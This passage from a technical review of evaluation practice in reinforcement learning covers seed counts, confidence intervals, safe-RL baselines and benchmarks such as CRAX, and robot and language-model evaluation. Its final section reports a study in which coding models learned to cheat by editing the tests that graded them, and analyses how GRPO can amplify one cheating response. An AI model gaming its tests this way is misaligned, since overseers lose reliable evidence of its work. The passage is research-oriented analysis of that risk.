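Training two algorithms with the same seed doesn't ensure that their results are highly correlated. If they draw random numbers in a different order, the seed's effects on them soon become unrelated. With five pairs, the paired test uses a multiplier of 2.78, compared with 2.31 for the unpaired test, so it gives a narrower interval only if the correlation is above about 0.31. Pairing works best when the seed controls something both algorithms share, such as the layout of an obstacle course.

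*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable a few paired differences can be. It compares Connect Four programs based on a language model, trained with and without an extra reward for good moves. Over the first three seeds, the extra reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points on average, entirely because of one seed. Seven more seeds gave two gains, two losses and three ties, ranging from −17 to +17 points, with an average near zero. A sign test, which counts only how many pairs each version won, needs at least six pairs that all favor the same version to reach significance at the 5% level.

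### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing five algorithms with each other takes ten tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.5%. Mathieu and colleagues point out that comparing only a new algorithm with the other four takes just four tests, which makes the correction milder.

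The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, rather than the chance of making even one error. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its position in the list, and accepts the differences that correspond to it and to all the p-values before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the method accepts three differences, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

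Mguni and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction when they tested three limits on the number of actions their method could take. Their method had the higher average at all three limits, but no single difference was significant after correction. Corrections like Benjamini-Hochberg are suitable for deciding what to investigate next. Bonferroni is the better choice for claiming that one algorithm is safer than another, since even one false claim could do harm.

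### Re-testing a policy adds no training run

In all these procedures, $n$ is the number of training runs, so testing a finished policy on more episodes does not change $n$. Luan and colleagues played 800 new games with saved policies from their ten seeds and still counted ten training replicates.

*RE-0* (2026), a study of robot agents that act by writing code, shows that re-testing a trained model can miss differences between training runs. On a task called "spill", a newly trained model succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 34 of 50 before training. The same model succeeded in 49 of 50 tests under new conditions, so the first result wasn't due to easy tests. But when the researchers repeated the training with two new seeds, each resulting model succeeded in only 33 of 50 tests, no better than before training. On the other four tasks they retrained, the gains held up with every seed.

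### What published papers report

The available counts of published practice are from 2022. Mathieu and colleagues found 18 deep reinforcement learning papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning that used the MuJoCo robot simulator. Eleven of those used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. Jordan and colleagues examined 144 non-theoretical papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 131 (91%) compared algorithms on benchmarks and 51 (35%) included experiments on how an algorithm works.

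Practices vary widely among individual papers from 2026, though these are too few to establish how common each practice is. *RL-IF* (2026) uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors. With three runs, an interval of one standard error either side of the mean contains the true average only 58% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed. *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds with the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals, and describes this as the accepted method in the field. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on safe training, uses ten seeds and 99% intervals calculated from the normal distribution. With ten runs, these intervals contain the true average about 97% of the time at best. Corazza and colleagues used 50 seeds, which is unusual and was feasible because their tasks are small.

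The number of seeds makes a large difference when there are only a few. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended about 40% of the mean on either side with three seeds and 22% with five.

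## Baselines and benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning algorithms are harder to compare than ordinary ones because each has both a return and a cost. Researchers usually set a limit on the cost, disqualify the algorithms that exceed it, and rank the rest by return. They test new algorithms against familiar baselines on a shared benchmark. The ranking depends on the training seeds, how well researchers tune the baselines, and what they count as safe.

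### Ignoring the cost, or subtracting it

Plain PPO ignores cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei included it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to check that their tasks weren't trivially safe. If PPO stays within a task's cost limit anyway, the task can't show whether another algorithm's safety mechanism works. In *CRAX*, PPO stayed within the limit in three of the 24 settings (combinations of task and difficulty), and in two of those three it also earned the highest reward of any algorithm.

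The simplest way to make PPO safer is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on $r_t-w\,c_t$. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right weight $w$ before training. If it is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. With $w=1$ on every task in *CRAX*, the average cost was 1 for a humanoid with a speed limit and 151 for a robot pushing a block, against a cost limit of 25.

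Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty with SAC. They trained a simulated vehicle to follow a winding line that sometimes leaves the lane. With a penalty of 1 for each unsafe step, only 1.8% of test episodes were safe. A penalty of 1,000 made every episode safe, but the typical distance from the line rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Their own method was also safe in every episode and stayed at 0.53 metres, so the large penalty had made the policy more cautious than necessary.

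### PPO-Lagrangian and its multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight during training. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \left[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-b\right)\right]$$

where $b$ is the cost limit and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of one unit of cost. The program learns one value function for reward and another for cost, and computes an advantage estimate from each. PPO then uses $\hat A^r_t-\lambda\hat A^c_t$ in place of the usual advantage. After each batch, the program compares the average cost $\hat J_c$ of the latest episodes with the limit and updates the multiplier:

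$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-b)\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and the policy's average cost is 65. If the multiplier starts at zero and the cost stays at 65, the multiplier rises by 0.4 per update and reaches 4 after ten updates. If the cost then falls to 25, the multiplier stops rising but remains at 4, which may be far more than is needed to hold the cost there. If so, the cost keeps falling, perhaps to 5. At that cost the multiplier drops by only 0.2 per update, so the policy stays too cautious for a while. Eventually the multiplier is so low that the cost rises above the limit again.

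Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary update is an integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative term, which reacts to how fast the cost is changing. With $e_k=\hat J_{c,k}-b$, the multiplier is roughly

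$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\ K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(\hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1})\right)$$

The proportional term falls to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit, so it doesn't cause the overshoot in the example. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases.

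The evidence that PID control helps is mixed. In *CRAX*, the PID version exceeded the limit by less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning.

An oscillating multiplier can make training runs differ more. If the cost swings above and below the limit, two runs that stop after the same number of steps may stop at different points in the swing, so that one ends with a safe policy and the other with an unsafe one. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that the oscillation visibly disturbed the learning curves and that the results depended on the multiplier's step size. The effect was strongest in a method that uses a second network to choose a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented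 Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training such networks on regression targets to stabilize them.

In *CRAX*, however, a tenfold change in the multiplier's step size hardly affected the final cost on two of three tasks, where the average over three seeds stayed between 24.5 and 25.2. On the third task, a robot arm, the average ranged from 22.3 to 28.3. None of these studies measures how much of the variance between runs comes from the multiplier, which would require a comparison with runs that keep the multiplier fixed.

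### Five other ways to enforce the limit

CPO (constrained policy optimization) calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, so past errors don't accumulate. It makes linear approximations of the reward and the cost near the current policy, then looks for the best small step that keeps the approximate cost within the limit. It is a common baseline because it was the first general method for deep networks with a guarantee of staying near the limit at every update. That guarantee applies to ideal updates, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-Gymnasium* that the approximations sometimes produce bad updates. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods.

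FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space) starts from the same problem as CPO but avoids its computationally intensive matrix calculations. It first finds the best action probabilities that satisfy the cost limit and stay close to the current policy, then trains the network to match them as closely as possible.

P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective only when the estimated cost is over the limit. In the version that *CRAX* uses, the penalty's weight grows by 10% after a violation and shrinks by 10% otherwise. CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) uses each update to improve the reward if the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce the cost if it is not, with no multiplier or penalty. This simplicity makes CRPO a useful check on whether the more elaborate methods are worth their added complexity.

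Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the state the policy observes. The budget starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/b$ at each step, with an adjustment for discounting. Once it is gone, a penalty replaces the reward. The policy can therefore take more care when little budget is left, and the method is designed to keep every episode within the limit rather than the average.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

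OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first widely used set of physics-based tasks for safe reinforcement learning. It had 18 environments in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode had a new random layout, so a policy couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. Ray and colleagues recommended comparing algorithms on the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over all of training.

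Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo simulator through software that received no updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the tasks to run directly on MuJoCo and added new robots, speed limits, camera images and tasks with several agents. They also published a library of 16 algorithms and tested them in 54 environments. GS and colleagues took the three tasks in CORE-RL from this suite.

Simulation speed still limited how often researchers could repeat training. *CRAX* moves the simulation onto the GPU and runs between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU, and *CRAX* estimates that they would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

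Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, because most of the tasks CRAX inherited are now harder. But the researchers closely matched one task, an ant with a speed limit, and trained PPO-Lagrangian on both versions with ten seeds. In both, the reward came close to 3,000 and the cost oscillated around 25.

### The main results of CRAX

*CRAX* has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In three of them, a point-shaped robot moves to goals, circles a point or pushes a block. In two more, a humanoid runs with a speed limit or beneath a low ceiling. The other three use a two-legged walker on a path with hazards, a six-legged robot that has to keep some feet off the ground, and a robot arm. *CRAX* trains plain PPO and seven safe algorithms on every task and level, with ten seeds each and 500 million steps per run, for a total of 1,920 runs. It uses a cost limit of 25 and evaluates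 each final policy over 128 episodes.

The table gives the number of settings, out of 24, in which each algorithm's average cost was below 25. An algorithm wins a setting if it has the highest reward among the algorithms that were safe in that setting. The third column is recalculated from the published averages with a limit 5% higher.

| Algorithm | Safe settings | Safe with a limit of 26.25 | Wins |
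|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 19 | 23 | 1 |
| Sauté (with PPO) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 19 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 22 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 20 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the settings but came first in only two. P3O came first most often and was safe in 71%. No algorithm was best at everything, so the choice depends on whether a user cares more about staying within the limit or about reward.

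The columns of safe settings are of limited use because the counts are sensitive to the exact cost limit. Raising the limit by 5% increases CRPO's count from 14 to 20. A 5% difference in cost could be chance, since the 95% intervals with ten seeds extend about 5% either side of the mean on the easiest tasks and much further on the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian's only unsafe result was an average cost of 25.3. It ranked first on the easiest goal task, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, because FOCOPS, with a reward of 37.2, exceeded the limit with a cost of 25.1.

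Such near misses are expected. More reward usually means more cost, so a good algorithm keeps its cost just under the limit. If its true average cost were exactly at the limit of 25, the measured average would exceed 25 about half the time. Of the 120 results for PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, 33 are within one point of the limit.

Wins also need careful interpretation. One of P3O's eight wins came at the hardest level of the six-legged task, where it earned a reward of 0.1. Plain PPO earned 15.6 there, with a cost of 136. All the safe algorithms had learned to do practically nothing, and P3O won by doing slightly more than the others.

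### Twenty seeds, and one badly chosen setting

To decide how many seeds to use, *CRAX* trained every algorithm 20 times on the easiest level of each task. It measured the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over tasks, algorithms, reward and cost. The half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still around 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

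An interval computed from only a few seeds can also be too narrow. On the block-pushing and robot-arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, and it was impossible to tell from those scores that later runs would differ.

The researchers conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten. Ten is reasonable for estimating an average but too few for estimating how often training fails, which keeps the intervals wide on the hardest tasks. Even if all ten runs go well, up to 26% of future runs could be worse than the worst of them, by the calculation given earlier.

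More seeds can't correct a badly tuned baseline. The main comparison in CRAX used a PPO clip setting of $\epsilon=0.3$, along with other defaults that came from a library for unconstrained walking and running. With these settings and ten seeds, FOCOPS earned 64 on the easiest block-pushing task and PPO-Lagrangian earned 27. In a separate set of experiments, with three seeds and 300 million steps, the researchers changed one setting at a time:

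| Algorithm | Reward with clip 0.3 | Reward with clip 0.1 | Average cost with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 81 | 24.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 31 | 81 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34 | 82 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS doesn't use clipping and earned a reward of 50 in these experiments, so the change reversed the ranking. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only three seeds, because all three algorithms improved by a similar amount and the reward more than doubled each time. FOCOPS also improved with different settings, reaching 71 after a change to the term that keeps it close to the previous policy, though in longer runs. The effect of clipping also depends on the task. On the easiest goal task, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward only from 34 to 37.

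Sauté did badly in CRAX, perhaps partly because of its settings. With the default penalty of 1 for a spent budget, its average cost on the goal task was 94. Raising the penalty to 20 reduced the cost to 12 but also reduced the reward from 35 to −11. In its inventors' experiments on a similar task with a car, Sauté had an average cost of 0.22 and performed the task almost as well as unconstrained training. A baseline's low score may therefore reflect its settings more than the method. If researchers tune a new algorithm but run older ones with default settings, they can report an improvement that comes only from the tuning.

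### What "safe" means in a results table

In its tables, *CRAX* counts an algorithm as safe in a setting if its cost, averaged over all episodes and all ten seeds, is below 25. This average can hide unsafe episodes and unsafe policies.

Suppose ten training runs give the following policies. Eight of them have no cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest, so each has an average cost of 10. The other two have a cost of 80 in every episode. The overall average is

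$$\frac{8\times10+2\times80}{10}=24$$

and the algorithm counts as safe. Judged one policy at a time, two of the ten exceed the limit on average cost by a factor of three. Judged by episode, 28% of episodes cost more than 25. If the requirement is that at most 5% of a policy's episodes may exceed the limit, which is the kind of test used in CORE-RL, all ten policies fail.

| Definition of "safe" | Result |
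|---|---|
| Average over all runs and episodes is below 25 | Safe |
| A policy's own average is below 25 | 8 of 10 policies are safe |
| At most 5% of a policy's episodes exceed 25 | No policy is safe |

In practice, an algorithm's average cost can be modest even when some episodes have very high costs. *Saute RL* reports the mean and the 90th and 99th percentiles of cost for the car task. PID-Lagrangian had an average cost of 13.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 48, and one in a hundred at least 83. TRPO-Lagrangian had an average of 16.7 and a 90th percentile of 51. Both would count as safe under a limit of 25 on average cost. These figures come from episodes during training, so they combine the behaviour of many successive policies.

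A Lagrangian algorithm may not even satisfy the limit on average. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25 in the hardest MetaDrive setting, and 39.2% of test episodes exceeded it. The catastrophes mentioned earlier, with costs above 100, made up 31.6% of episodes, which is enough to put the average cost above 31.6. During training, the multiplier pushes the cost towards the limit, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will satisfy it.

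A team that needs most episodes to cost less than 25 could train with a lower limit, but this reduces reward. In *CRAX*, lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it.

A policy can also have a low cost because it hardly does anything. In the same MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming found that 28.6% of episodes with their own method, which appeared safer, had no cost but almost no return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. On a car-racing task, none of their policies completed one stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven less far. This is why CORE-RL counts an unfinished task as a failure.

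### Reporting the worst seed

Yun and colleagues used a stricter protocol. They trained every method with the same ten seeds, chose one checkpoint from each run and tested it for 1,000 episodes. They counted an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfied every constraint. For each method, they reported the share of safe episodes across all 10,000 and the lowest share for any single seed.

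The methods were tested on the lane-keeping vehicle and a drone that has to fly a loop under a ceiling. Two of the baselines, CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC, were trained with a cost limit of zero.

| Method | Vehicle: all seeds | Vehicle: worst seed | Drone: all seeds | Drone: worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% |
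| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| The new method, PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper doesn't report each seed's safety rate, but the averages give a good idea of them. For CPO on the drone task, the interquartile mean over ten seeds is 83.3%. This fits exactly if seven policies were safe in every episode and three in none, because dropping the two lowest and two highest rates leaves one policy at 0% and five at 100%. For SAC-Lagrangian on the vehicle, the mean of 30.0% and interquartile mean of 16.7% fit three policies that were always safe and seven that never were.

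If so, the 70% for CPO doesn't describe any single policy CPO produced. A team that trained CPO once would have had about a 70% chance of getting a policy with 1,000 safe episodes in a row, enough to certify a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The certificate would be correct for that policy, but the next run of the same code would have about a 30% chance of producing a policy that exceeds the ceiling in every episode.

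PS2-RL's safety record comes from a final layer that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. The layer allows only actions after which a backup policy can still return the robot to a small region where a simple controller is proved safe. When Yun and colleagues switched the layer off in their best drone policy, the drone violated the ceiling constraint in all 1,000 episodes. Their theorem covers any network placed in front of the layer, so retraining that network with a new seed doesn't require a new safety proof. The theorem assumes an exact model of the robot and a starting state from which the backup policy can recover. Ten successful runs are too few to show that future runs will be safe, so that claim depends on the proof.

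The comparison is less conclusive about the baselines. Yun and colleagues gave them the same network sizes and learning settings as their own method wherever these applied, but settings that suit one algorithm may not suit another, as the clipping experiments in CRAX show. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian might be more reliable if they were tuned separately.

Papers with fewer seeds can report the result of each one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for three seeds and reports the rate of violations and the excess cost as well as the average. One of its methods had a lower cost than the other in all three seeds in two environments, and in two of three seeds elsewhere. Readers can see from these results that the evidence from retraining is weak, because all three seeds would agree a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. The confidence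 intervals in the same tables account only for the choice of test tasks.

### Which checkpoint to test

A training run produces many policies, and researchers have to decide which one represents it. *CRAX* uses the last policy. This is simple and leaves no room to pick a favourable one, but if the cost oscillates, the last policy may be a bad one. Yun and colleagues tested each run for ten episodes at regular intervals, used these tests to choose one checkpoint, and then ran that checkpoint for the 1,000 episodes they report.

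A team choosing among checkpoints needs the separate final test for the same reason as a team choosing among policies. If 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 30, with a standard deviation of 20 between episodes, and each is tested on ten episodes, the lowest test average will typically be about 18. That checkpoint would appear to meet a limit of 25, although its true average cost exceeds it.

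Ten episodes per checkpoint are enough to weed out very bad checkpoints but not to find very safe ones, because a policy that is unsafe in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of completing all ten without a violation. Running more episodes would make the choice of checkpoint more reliable.

When reported results come from selected checkpoints, a team that deploys the last checkpoint may get a less safe policy than those results suggest. A fair comparison uses the same selection rule and the same number of candidate checkpoints for every algorithm.

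### Violations during training

Everything so far concerns finished policies. If a robot learns in the real world, collisions during training also matter, and a table of final costs omits them. OpenAI released Safety Gym with this problem in mind and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

The measure that Ray and colleagues recommend is the average cost over all of training. *CRAX* instead averages only the excess over the limit and divides it by the limit:

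$$\frac{1}{b\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(\hat J_c(t)-b,\ 0\right)dt$$

The difference matters when an algorithm exceeds the cost limit early in training and stays below it later. If the average cost is 45 per episode in the first half of training and 5 in the second, the overall average is 25, exactly at the limit. The CRAX measure is 0.4, because the low cost later on doesn't offset the earlier excess.

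The researchers calculated this measure for PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. P3O, which had the most wins, also had the most excess cost during training on nearly every task. For the humanoid with a speed limit, it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average over all of training. All four algorithms ended within the limit on that task, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. P3O's early violations do no harm in simulation, but they could rule it out for training on a physical robot.

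Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, also report violations during training separately from return, using ten seeds. They trained PPO to steer an agent through a simulated city, with a shield that learned which manoeuvres were likely to be unsafe. On the larger map, the shield reduced total violations during training by 87% compared with the same kind of PPO without a shield, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian version.

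Like the returns logged during training, these totals can't replace test episodes of the final policy. An algorithm can have a poor training record and still produce a final policy that passes certification.

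## Systems that can be trained only once or a few times

Many teams can't train a policy 50 or 100 times. With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene by hand after every test episode, and with a large language model, each training run takes a lot of computation. A few runs are weak evidence about the next one. If three runs all produce an acceptable policy, we can be 95% confident only that a fourth will do so with a probability of at least 37%. A team in this position can still certify the policy it has and find out whether its training runs differ by a lot.

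### Training seeds and repeat tests on a robot arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured both kinds of variation on a physical robot. It used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded movements, without reward or exploration. But separating differences between training runs from luck in the tests is the same problem as in reinforcement learning.

The robot was an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. It had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. An operator recorded demonstrations by steering the arm, and Cowling trained four types of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of them. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from models pretrained on data from other robots. For a given number of demonstrations, every model was trained on the same set, regardless of seed.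 Each test consisted of ten episodes, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same trained network twice. The two results differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and 40 of the 120 arrangements switched between success and failure. If each episode had been an independent draw at the network's average success rate, about 44 would have switched. Two networks tested on ten episodes each therefore have to differ by about six successes before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

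To see whether training seeds add to this, Cowling divided the spread between networks by the spread that chance alone would produce. A ratio of 1 means the networks differ no more than expected by chance.

| Policy | Networks per data size | Successes, 12 demonstrations | Successes, 200 demonstrations | Spread between networks | Spread between repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 4 | 1 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 1.4 | not measured |
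| π0.5 | 3 | 16 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 4 | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 1.6 | not measured |
| Diffusion Policy | 2 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 30 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Only Diffusion Policy's networks clearly differed by more than chance (p = 0.02). With 100 demonstrations, the policy trained from one seed succeeded in six of ten episodes. The policy from the other seed succeeded in none, both in the first test and when Cowling repeated it, so the two policies probably did differ. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had failed produced a policy that succeeded seven times, while the other seed's policy succeeded three times. This reversal may not be real, because the better policy succeeded only twice when Cowling tested it again six days later.

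SmolVLA networks trained with different seeds differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all. The demonstrations began with a pause of about three seconds, and some networks seem to have learned to stay still. With 200 demonstrations, the four networks failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their 10 episodes (p = 0.001). In the episodes that started, their success rates were statistically indistinguishable.

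One ACT seed succeeded in 19 of 50 episodes, while each of the others succeeded in 27 or 28. Cowling doesn't claim an effect, having singled out that seed only after seeing the results. The two π0.5 seeds succeeded in 65% and 64% of episodes. The choice of which weights to train mattered far more. An earlier version of π0.5, in which training adjusted only 0.07% of the weights, succeeded in four of 110 episodes, and training it with more seeds would only have confirmed that it fails reliably.

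With so few episodes, only a very large seed effect would be detectable, so the results for ACT and π0.5 don't prove that their seeds are equivalent. Even perfect scores would support only weak guarantees. If one network succeeds in all ten episodes, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 74%. If four networks in a row are acceptable, we can conclude with the same confidence that the next one has at least a 47% chance of being acceptable.

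Physical tests also have scoring errors. Cowling checked the operator's notes against joint and camera recordings and corrected 27 of 1,340 episodes (2%), which reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. Certifying a failure rate below 1% requires more accurate scoring than the operator's notes provided.

### Few real trials and many simulated ones

Robot studies often rely on 10 to 60 real trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). If a policy succeeds in all of 20 trials, the lower bound of a two-sided 95% interval on its success rate is 83%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey also calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

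Graded scores, which record how far the robot got rather than only whether it succeeded, give more information per trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a method of this kind that reduced the number of real trials by about 45%. One difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with graded scores. However, the result then describes average progress, which can be high even for a robot that always drops the object at the last moment.

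Simulated trials are another way to save real ones. Vincent and colleagues, as described earlier, add a known limit on the gap between simulation and reality to the simulated bound. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the gap instead. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real trial in the simulator and uses these pairs to correct a much larger set of simulations. In its simplest form the estimate is

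$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

where $Y_i$ is the score of a real trial, $f_i$ is the score of its simulated twin, and the last term averages $N$ further simulations. If the simulations average 80% and the real trials score six points lower than their twins, the estimate is 74%.

With many simulations, most of the uncertainty comes from the paired differences. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the differences have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho > 0.5$, so a simulator that predicts individual outcomes badly doesn't help, even if its average is right.

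The experiments by Badithela and colleagues fit this pattern. They tested two policies that pick up objects with a robot arm. SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about zero. The guarantee assumes that test situations are independent draws from one distribution, and that the tester chooses at random which ones to try on the real robot. This assumption held only approximately, because the researchers had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from an existing library.

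Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need no pairs and no assumption about the simulator. Their method tests every possible value $\mu$ of the robot's true average score by betting against it. Each imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each real trial the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda$, and after a score of $y$ the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\,(y-\mu)$$

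If $\mu$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out each value whose gambler's wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

The simulators only set the stakes. Suppose we want to rule out a success rate of 50%, using the most aggressive setting. If the simulator predicts 75%, the recommended stake is 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and eight successes in a row are enough. If it predicts 95%, the stake is 1.8, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and five in a row are enough, but a failure would lose 90% of the wealth instead of half. A bad simulator therefore widens the interval but does not invalidate it, and the tester may stop at any time. The real trials still have to be independent, with scores in a known range. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the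 intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of older methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

*X4Val* (2026) also doesn't need matched pairs. It trains a neural network to predict real results from other data, which can include simulations and records of earlier versions of the policy. Using those records would be convenient for a team that retrains often, but Chen and Weng point out that the method's guarantee holds only in the limit of many trials.

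| Method | Requirement for the simulated data | Valid with few real trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | Known limit on the gap to reality | Yes |
| SureSim | A simulated twin for each real trial | Yes |
| X4Val | A prediction for each real trial | Not guaranteed |
| Betting | None | Yes, and at any stopping time |

With all four, a retrained policy needs new real trials.

### Language models trained with several seeds

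A language model is also a policy, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as its actions and complete responses as its episodes. Many recent studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO without a value function, to train such models. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

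Average accuracy changes little when researchers repeat this stage with a new seed. In *PRIOR* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about images. Over three seeds, its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points from one starting point and 0.2 from another. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 and 0.7 points for two reasoning models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code and finds about 0.5 points or less with 32 billion parameters and up to 1 point with seven billion. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, the best and worst of three seeds differed by at most 0.9 points.

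Other measurements varied more, even in the same runs. In *PRIOR*, the standard deviation was 3.4 points on a benchmark of scientific charts. In *QLPO*, the length of the larger model's responses varied by 12% of the average, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

Each of these figures comes from only three runs, too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times the measured value. Because several studies agree, the true standard deviation of average accuracy is unlikely to be much larger than measured, but this agreement doesn't rule out a rare bad run. The runs in each comparison also start from the same pretrained model, so the results don't include variation from pretraining.

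Results can vary between runs by more than the published error bars, even when only the seed differs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares fine-tuning runs of this kind and finds that they vary by about twice the benchmark's usual sampling error.

### Why safety measures can vary more

Measures of safety can depend much more on the seed. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model in an environment where it could cheat, for example by editing the tests that graded its work. Strong penalties for suspected cheating reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Suppose a team trains a model in such an environment ten times without a penalty, and seven runs end with a model that cheats, two collapse and one ends with an honest model. The 95% interval for the share of runs that end in cheating would be 35% to 93%. A team that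 trained only once and got the honest model could easily conclude that the environment was safe.

The way GRPO rewards rare successes could produce such differences between runs. If a model writes 16 responses to a hard problem and the only one that passes does so by cheating, that response gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26, so the update strongly favours cheating. But the model must first produce a response that cheats. If one response in 100,000 cheats at the start and a run has 230 steps with 256 responses each, about 45% of runs will include at least one such response. A single response can therefore make two runs with the same settings end very differently.

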